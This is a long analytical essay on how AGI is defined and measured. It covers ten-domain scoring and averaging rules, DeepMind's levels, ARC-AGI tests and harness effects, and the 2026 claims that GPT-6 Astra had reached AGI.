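|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are well out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures from the same table. Anyone could score a newer model, because the definition describes tasks and does not depend on a fixed set of questions. This also makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the test questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues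 expect different people to publish different estimates, and leave readers to judge whether each grader was reasonable, so no grader has the authority to settle a dispute.

In Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than they would expect of a typical college graduate. They leave out physical skills and do not try to measure economic value. They also list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or do all AI research by itself. A government that waited for a rival's AI to score 100 per cent could therefore miss the arrival of the capability it feared most.

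### How the choice of average changes the result

Adding ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to averaging them, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that earns nine of the ten points for speed but retains nothing between sessions, and asks whether it should be called generally intelligent.

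Other ways of combining the scores penalise a weak domain more than the arithmetic mean does. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A stricter rule counts only the lowest score. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent but scores zero under both of these rules. A system that scores 80 per cent in all ten domains gets 80 per cent under all three.

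| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks in nine domains, zero in memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% in every domain | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a pass mark of 75 per cent, both systems would count as AGI by the arithmetic mean, but only the balanced one would by the other two measures. With a pass mark of 85 per cent, only the system without memory would count as AGI by the arithmetic mean, and neither system would by the other two measures.

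The choice among the three rules makes no difference at a threshold of exactly 100 per cent, because each requires full marks in every area. It can matter at the lower thresholds people use in practice. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) forecasts when a company will release a model that scores above 95 per cent. A system with 55 per cent in memory storage and full marks elsewhere would pass that threshold with an arithmetic mean of 95.5 per cent but miss it with a geometric mean of about 94.2 per cent.

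Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes an alternative to the simple mean, which raises each domain score to a chosen power, averages the results and then reverses the power. A power of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and lower powers give weak domains more influence. Fourati averages the outcomes over all powers from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single power. Under this method, GPT-4's score falls from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent (one point above the total in the table) to 24 per cent.

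Fourati's method still requires choosing a replacement for zeros, which would otherwise reduce several of these averages to zero. Fourati uses a tiny positive number, and so reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5 when its zero for memory storage should strictly make the figure zero. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. For the system with full marks in nine domains, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 25 per cent, and replacing it with a thousandth gives 50 per cent, although no examiner could tell either replacement from zero.

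How the domains are divided can matter even more than how their scores are averaged. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces an older list of abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, that treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Later versions of the theory separate them, so Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason to do the same. But if a grader merged the two and weighted the nine remaining domains equally, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61 per cent, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54, even though the model's memory would be no better.

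Researchers who start from the same psychological theory can also choose very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total to sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that human thought depends heavily on having a body. A system with perfect reasoning but no sensory or motor ability would score 50 per cent. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a minimum for each family of abilities at each level instead of averaging across them, and a system reaches a level only if it meets every minimum. The level it labels AGI also requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which Hendrycks and colleagues assign to a separate kind of AI.

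### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has mostly avoided a single score. Its Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues first published in 2023, rates systems on two scales, performance and generality. They modeled it on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is the depth of a system's abilities, meaning how it compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

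*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues. "Competent" AGI performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th, and "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a virtuoso in a narrow field. The general-purpose chatbots of 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. According to jasmi.news, Morris and colleagues thought most people who talk about AGI mean roughly the Competent level.

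Separating the two scales avoids the common confusion between how general a system is and how good it is. But "most tasks" is about as vague as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter, because someone has to decide which tasks to count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the framework has several grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) covers this objection too. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

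A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The ten faculties only partly overlap with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. For instance, the paper does not list mathematics or general knowledge separately, and it treats speed as something to measure alongside the faculties.

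Burnell and colleagues object that earlier tests, including the ten-domain definition, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They want a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to take the same tests under the same conditions as the machines. The questions would be kept private, and an independent third party would audit the questions and the results. Each system would receive a profile showing what percentage of the human sample it beat in each faculty.

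This design is much better for settling disputes, but it is not yet ready to use. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also do not name a profile that would count as AGI. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would be "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", and that even one at the 99th percentile in all of them would need further scrutiny.

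Most people would fail the median test. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. The scores are related, so the true share is higher, but still a minority. A system close to the median could pass one day and fail the next, because AI systems can give very different answers when they repeat the same task.

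Any score for the models of 2026 also depends on how the grader treats tools and other aids. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that the result then depends on the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and regard web search and very long inputs as "capability contortions" that hide a missing memory. A model that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day might earn most of the points for memory storage from one grader and none from another.

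### Minimal AGI and the 1911 test

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, uses his own scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent and gave 65 per cent as a provisional estimate. Two months earlier, he had told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

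Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first has to pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of how the system works then spend months looking for something that most people can do and it cannot. If they find nothing, the system passes. The second stage is meant to catch what any fixed test can miss because developers can prepare for the questions they expect. But the result depends on how hard and how long the teams look, and it comes months after the system became able to pass. The test also needs the developer's full cooperation, so a rival government could not use it on a laboratory that wanted to keep its progress secret.

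Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has proposed a very different test, which Kanchwala (2026) calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI would arrive in two to three years, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) takes this to mean 2028 or 2029.

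Almost no human could pass the 1911 test, so its bar is close to Legg's full AGI. A system could be minimal AGI for years and still fail the test. A system could also, in principle, pass while being very bad at everyday tasks, which is why Hassabis's wider definition still requires human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. The test is attractive because a success would be spectacular and easy to date. Physicists know what the right equations look like, and nobody could attribute a correct derivation to memorization if the training data really stopped in 1911.

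Keeping later knowledge out of the 1911 training data would be hard. A modern footnote in a scanned book or a misdated document could give away part of the answer, and so could an examiner's hints. Einstein had also published special relativity in 1905 and had predicted by 1911 that gravity bends light, so the examiners would have to agree on how much of the remaining work on general relativity the system must do alone. A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models. The test also requires a system trained specially for it, so a company could have AGI without ever running the test.

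### Questions written for forecasters

Forecasting platforms have to define AGI because they must eventually decide who was right. On Metaculus, question writers set the resolution criteria before forecasting starts. The site's question on human-machine parity relies on exams alone. Another question, which asked when developers would announce the first general AI system, required a single system to do four things. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test that included images and sound, assemble a complicated model car by controlling a robot, and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It also had to average at least 90 per cent on a large multi-subject exam, with no subject below 75 per cent.

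The exam requirement sets both an average score and a minimum for each subject, so a high score in law could not make up for a very low one in physics. The model car requirement shows that two precise definitions can conflict, because a system without a robot body could score 100 per cent under the ten-domain definition, which leaves out physical skill, and never satisfy the Metaculus question. The question also depended on a public announcement, so a forecaster could win by correctly predicting when a company would reveal its system, even if the company had built it a year earlier.

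Khoja and Hiscott's forecast has the same limitation, since it concerns a public release. Khoja, who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Substack readers, Khoja kept these numbers but was more confident in them because of newer models.

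People can also check precise forecasts against what happens, which they can't do with predictions that AGI is "close" or "a long way off". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

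### What a score settles between rivals

Khoja and Hiscott defend scoring on similar grounds. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AGI was about a decade away, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had spoken of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. The two may have disagreed about the technology or had different machines in mind. Forecasting the same ten scores could show which. Khoja and Hiscott's analysis suggests that any disagreement about the technology would be over long-term memory storage. They think it needs a breakthrough, but expect ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses.

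*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, adds that the list of domains comes from earlier psychology, so nobody can drop an awkward domain after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition. But the framework distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later decisions made specifically for AI about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results. The cut-off is also a choice. Marcus put his name to a definition that requires 100 per cent, yet according to AGI Society he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also proposed ten tasks on which eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

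This objection would matter more between states than it does among researchers, who can recalculate a score with different weights and publish both versions. A treaty needs one set of weights, and by the time governments negotiated it they would know roughly how their own systems scored. Each would have reason to favour weights that put its rival past the threshold first. An arbitrary threshold can still work if both sides accept it, as Schelling's focal points show, and 100 per cent is more conspicuous than 95.

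The geometric mean is the easiest score to keep low on purpose. A laboratory that wanted to avoid being labelled an AGI developer could leave out hearing. Its system would then score at most 90 per cent by the arithmetic mean and zero by the geometric mean, but would be almost as useful for weapons research or breaking into networks. Stricter averages reduce the risk of calling an unbalanced system AGI too early, but make it easier for a state to keep a dangerous system officially below the threshold.

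## ARC-AGI, a test series renewed as models caught up

Definitions that score AGI by domain mostly measure what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this is a poor measure of intelligence, because with enough training data a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at almost any task. His 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence", defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that standard, a program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten games.

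Chollet's ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests consist of unfamiliar puzzles that require almost no prior knowledge. He published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests and has added two more versions. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best AI systems now score above 95 per cent on all three versions, but the foundation still does not call any of these systems AGI.

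### Coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the first grids contain green outlines on black, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grids, the cells inside the closed outlines are yellow and nothing else has changed. The solver should then fill the closed outlines in the new grid with yellow and leave the open ones alone. Solving this puzzle requires an idea of "inside" but no language or schooling. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers does not help.

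People solve these puzzles in about 30 seconds on average, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports human scores of 97 and 98 per cent. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20 per cent with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 per cent in 2024, although developers had made their models far larger in between. By the end of 2024, specialised competition entries had reached 55.5 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024).

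That December, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent. With 172 times as much computing power it scored 87.5 per cent, at about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought the test was becoming less useful, because a combination of competition programs that used little computing power could now score 81 per cent, though nobody thought those programs were close to general intelligence.

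ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles required several steps or several interacting rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among the test's goals. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept those that at least two had solved, so its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

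Models caught up with the second test in little more than a year. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize put the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6 per cent. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85 per cent, according to company figures collected in There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize in December with 91.25 per cent.

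The foundation suspected that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by ARC's code numbers, although the prompt didn't include the numbers' meanings or the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third version, treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It also describes how a laboratory could deliberately prepare a model for the test. The laboratory would have the model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the successful attempts. After millions of these, few puzzles of that type would still be new to the model.

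### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or select a cell. It receives no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the player's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The foundation allows only a little extra credit for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the total.

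Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Anyone who got stuck does not affect the baseline but would score zero for that level. This is partly why the average person scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48 per cent.

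At launch the leading models all scored 0.5 per cent or less. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.2 per cent set later that month. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Models took less than six months to reach a high score on this test, compared with five years on the first.

### The same model on both sides of a cut-off

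Astra also scored 62.7 per cent on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness. In the foundation's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

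Allowing more reasoning raised Astra's score mainly in the standard harness, from 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, the score stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. In an adapter run at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

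If a treaty defined AGI as a score of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would count as AGI in one harness but not the other. If the pass mark were instead 48 per cent, OpenAI's estimate for the average person, Astra would pass in both harnesses at maximum reasoning but fail in the standard harness at the low setting. That estimate is based on the public games, which are easier than those in Astra's test, so the average person would probably score lower on Astra's test.

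Later models' scores also depend on the harness. In the table below, GPT-6 Astra's standard-harness score comes from the foundation, and the other three standard-harness scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The best listed scores come from the foundation's results table, which does not state the harness, but Faisal makes clear that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon used an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
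|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes which company is ahead. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score overall.

The foundation defends the standard harness because it compares models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. OpenAI objects that the harness discards a model's reasoning after each action, which OpenAI's products do not do, so the model has to work out the game afresh every turn. With two general settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses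 built for the benchmark but allows settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but its argument is good. The human testers did not forget their plans after each move. A government assessing a rival's system would also want to know what it could do as its owner runs it. The adapter result is therefore the better guide to Astra's abilities, while the standard result measures how well a model performs with an unhelpful interface.

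### Whether the goalposts moved

Astra's release prompted announcements that AGI had arrived, but the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. It also said it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Some people see this as changing the standard for AGI whenever models come close to meeting it. Intenex, a user of the forum Hacker News, argued that the designers had repeatedly made the most famous test of progress towards AGI harder, and that a near-perfect score on it should count as AGI in effect. The foundation's own language encouraged this view. In 2024 it said that ARC-AGI-1 was meant to measure "the essence of intelligence", and it says that its official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level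 general intelligence.

The dates mostly support the foundation. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, three years before o3's result, and the foundation had already started on a third version by the time of that result. Chollet had also said throughout 2024 that passing the first test would not amount to AGI, so he did not invent these conditions after seeing a model succeed.

The tests also measured real changes in what AI could do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each version as a response to limits revealed by progress on the previous one. ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models, which soon became useful for programming, while language models without that kind of reasoning still do badly on it. ARC-AGI-3's designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, but Astra usually needed fewer.

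The series is much less useful for dating AGI. Its designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so models start with low scores on each new version almost by design. A score of 0.5 per cent in March 2026 was therefore a poor guide to how far away AGI was. In 2024, Chollet said we would know AGI had arrived when creating such puzzles became impossible. Nobody can observe that on a particular day, because designers who fail to find a puzzle might just not have looked hard enough.

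The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that Faisal says will require new ideas. If ordinary people find those tasks easy, the test will apply the same standard as before to another ability. If most people fail them, the standard will have risen above the foundation's own definition of AGI, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be much stronger.

### If rivals had to agree on a test

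A state could keep its system below a treaty's threshold without cheating, by insisting on the standard harness and a low reasoning setting and citing the foundation's practice as a precedent. Its rival could insist on the best score that anyone can get from the model. That score is closer to what the rival needs to know, but any finding that a model falls below the threshold would then stand only until someone got a higher one. OpenAI published its improved score for GPT-5.6 Sol less than three weeks after the foundation had listed the model at 7.8 per cent, and only the software around the model had changed.

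Secret questions would cause a different problem. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the foundation has to send the questions there, and it acknowledges a small risk that they leak. Competition entries run offline, which keeps the questions safer but means that entrants must hand over their systems. Two governments would likewise have to choose whether the examiner sends the questions to the laboratory or the laboratory gives the examiner a copy of its model, which it may regard as a state secret. Both might accept a neutral examiner with sealed computers, but each would have to trust that nobody had passed the questions to the other.

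The examiner would also need a steady supply of new questions. The foundation set up a game studio to produce its 135 games, and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. If a treaty took two years to negotiate, the test it named could easily become obsolete while the treaty was still in force.

Special preparation can make a system look more general than it is. OpenAI had trained the December 2024 o3 model on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the foundation had offered the puzzles for training, but how well o3 would have done without them is unclear. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the best commercial model's result a year earlier, although such a small model is very unlikely to have had the same range of abilities.

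A harness can also contain the preparation. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 that raised the model's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored zero with or without the harness. An inspector who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the system. To find out how much of a score came from preparation, the inspector would need new kinds of puzzle or access to the training data and the harness. A laboratory that gave this access would have to reveal far more than a score.

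## The claims that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI was here. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that AGI had arrived. Both statements have known dates, as a threshold event would, but neither shows outsiders that the claim is true, which a threshold event must also do.

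### What Brockman said

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes Brockman's strongest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and said that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". He then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

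When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract had ended in April, so no money depended on his answer.

Greg Brockman was less definite about the model in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected AI to cross most people's threshold for AGI with OpenAI's previous model, Astra or the next one. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

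At the briefing, Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would, and suggested that this could count as the start of the AGI era (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). He also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated", meaning that scores had reached the top. He did not name a test for AGI or explain in either remark why that ability or that score should mark its arrival. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans this means, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

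Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI. OpenAI's president had given a personal opinion at the company's briefing, so OpenAI got the headlines without taking a formal position.

### What Huang said

Huang said without qualification that "AGI has arrived". His post, which Kanchwala reproduces in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, also gave the number of Nvidia chips behind Astra, noted that OpenAI had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, and said that another 400,000 chips were coming. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

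Even the number of chips was unclear. Huang wrote of more than 100,000 "NVLink72". He almost certainly meant 100,000 chips, since OpenAI gave that figure too, but an NVLink72 rack holds 72 chips, and 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, far more than any known training cluster. An earlier version of his post, which he deleted, had said 300,000, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

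Huang had made a similar claim by a low standard in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to R&D World, he said an AI agent would count as AGI if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In August, he told investors on a call that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, TechSpot (2026) reports. His September post announced that a model had reached AGI, but it did not mention the billion-dollar company or describe any other standard.

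### Earlier claims and Altman's changing view

The claim that AGI had arrived dates back to at least 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued for it in an essay. In August 2026, before Astra came out, OpenAI's own chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, argued that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*).

Sam Altman has changed how he talks about AGI more than once. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. That autumn, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he described the company's aim as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the label hardly mattered. Shortly before Astra's release he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*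 (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists three answers from OpenAI's leaders about how close they were to AGI. One expected it by the end of the year, another put progress at 80 per cent, and Brockman spoke of a spiritual concept.

The research firm Forrester made a more careful claim that drew much less attention than Huang's. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the first of the four stages in which the firm expected AGI to arrive. Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025, over a year before Astra, so it is harder to accuse the firm of fitting the definition to the model. The criteria required three abilities: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools.

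Forrester's own scoring is less convincing. Forrester found that Astra barely passed the threshold on two of the three abilities, and that Astra lost what it had learned in a session when the session ended. The first stage also requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which most people would not call general. Setting the bar this low gave Forrester a test it could apply on a known date.

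### How Astra compared with proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests on 10 September. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Much of the comparison lacked results for Astra itself. The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

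There was plenty of evidence from ordinary benchmarks. The scores below are the ones OpenAI reported.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
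| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

None of these benchmarks has an agreed pass mark for AGI. If the pass mark were 90 per cent on each, Astra would pass in mathematics and fail the other five. It did best on problems with a definite answer and worst on office tasks, although OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

The required reliability also matters. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. An employer would probably care more about the 70-minute figure, while an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once might care more about the 12-hour one.

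Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet, at odds of 10 to 1, on ten tasks with a pass mark of eight. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. According to a brief summary by Daily News, Marcus thought Astra met only one or two. That would be far short of passing, but Marcus had a stake in the bet, and judging some of the tasks is a matter of taste. The video game task comes closest to having a published result, because Astra quickly learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Those games are tiny compared with commercial ones, so it remains unclear whether Astra could master a commercial game within hours.

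Forrester objects that several of Marcus's tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than AGI. This is fair if the list is used as a minimum standard, since one task is to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not do. Still, a system that completed eight of the ten would be hard to dismiss.

### What the experts disagreed about

Marcus praised Astra but criticised the claims made about it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the model's release, Marcus (2026) called it a genuine advance. It had solved the ARC games partly by writing compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. He did not know how robust this ability was and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts, but not sceptics, an early look at the model.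 In reply to Huang's announcement, Marcus said that it offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He was judging it by whether it could surprise an expert, which is a demanding standard for a system meant to match people in general.

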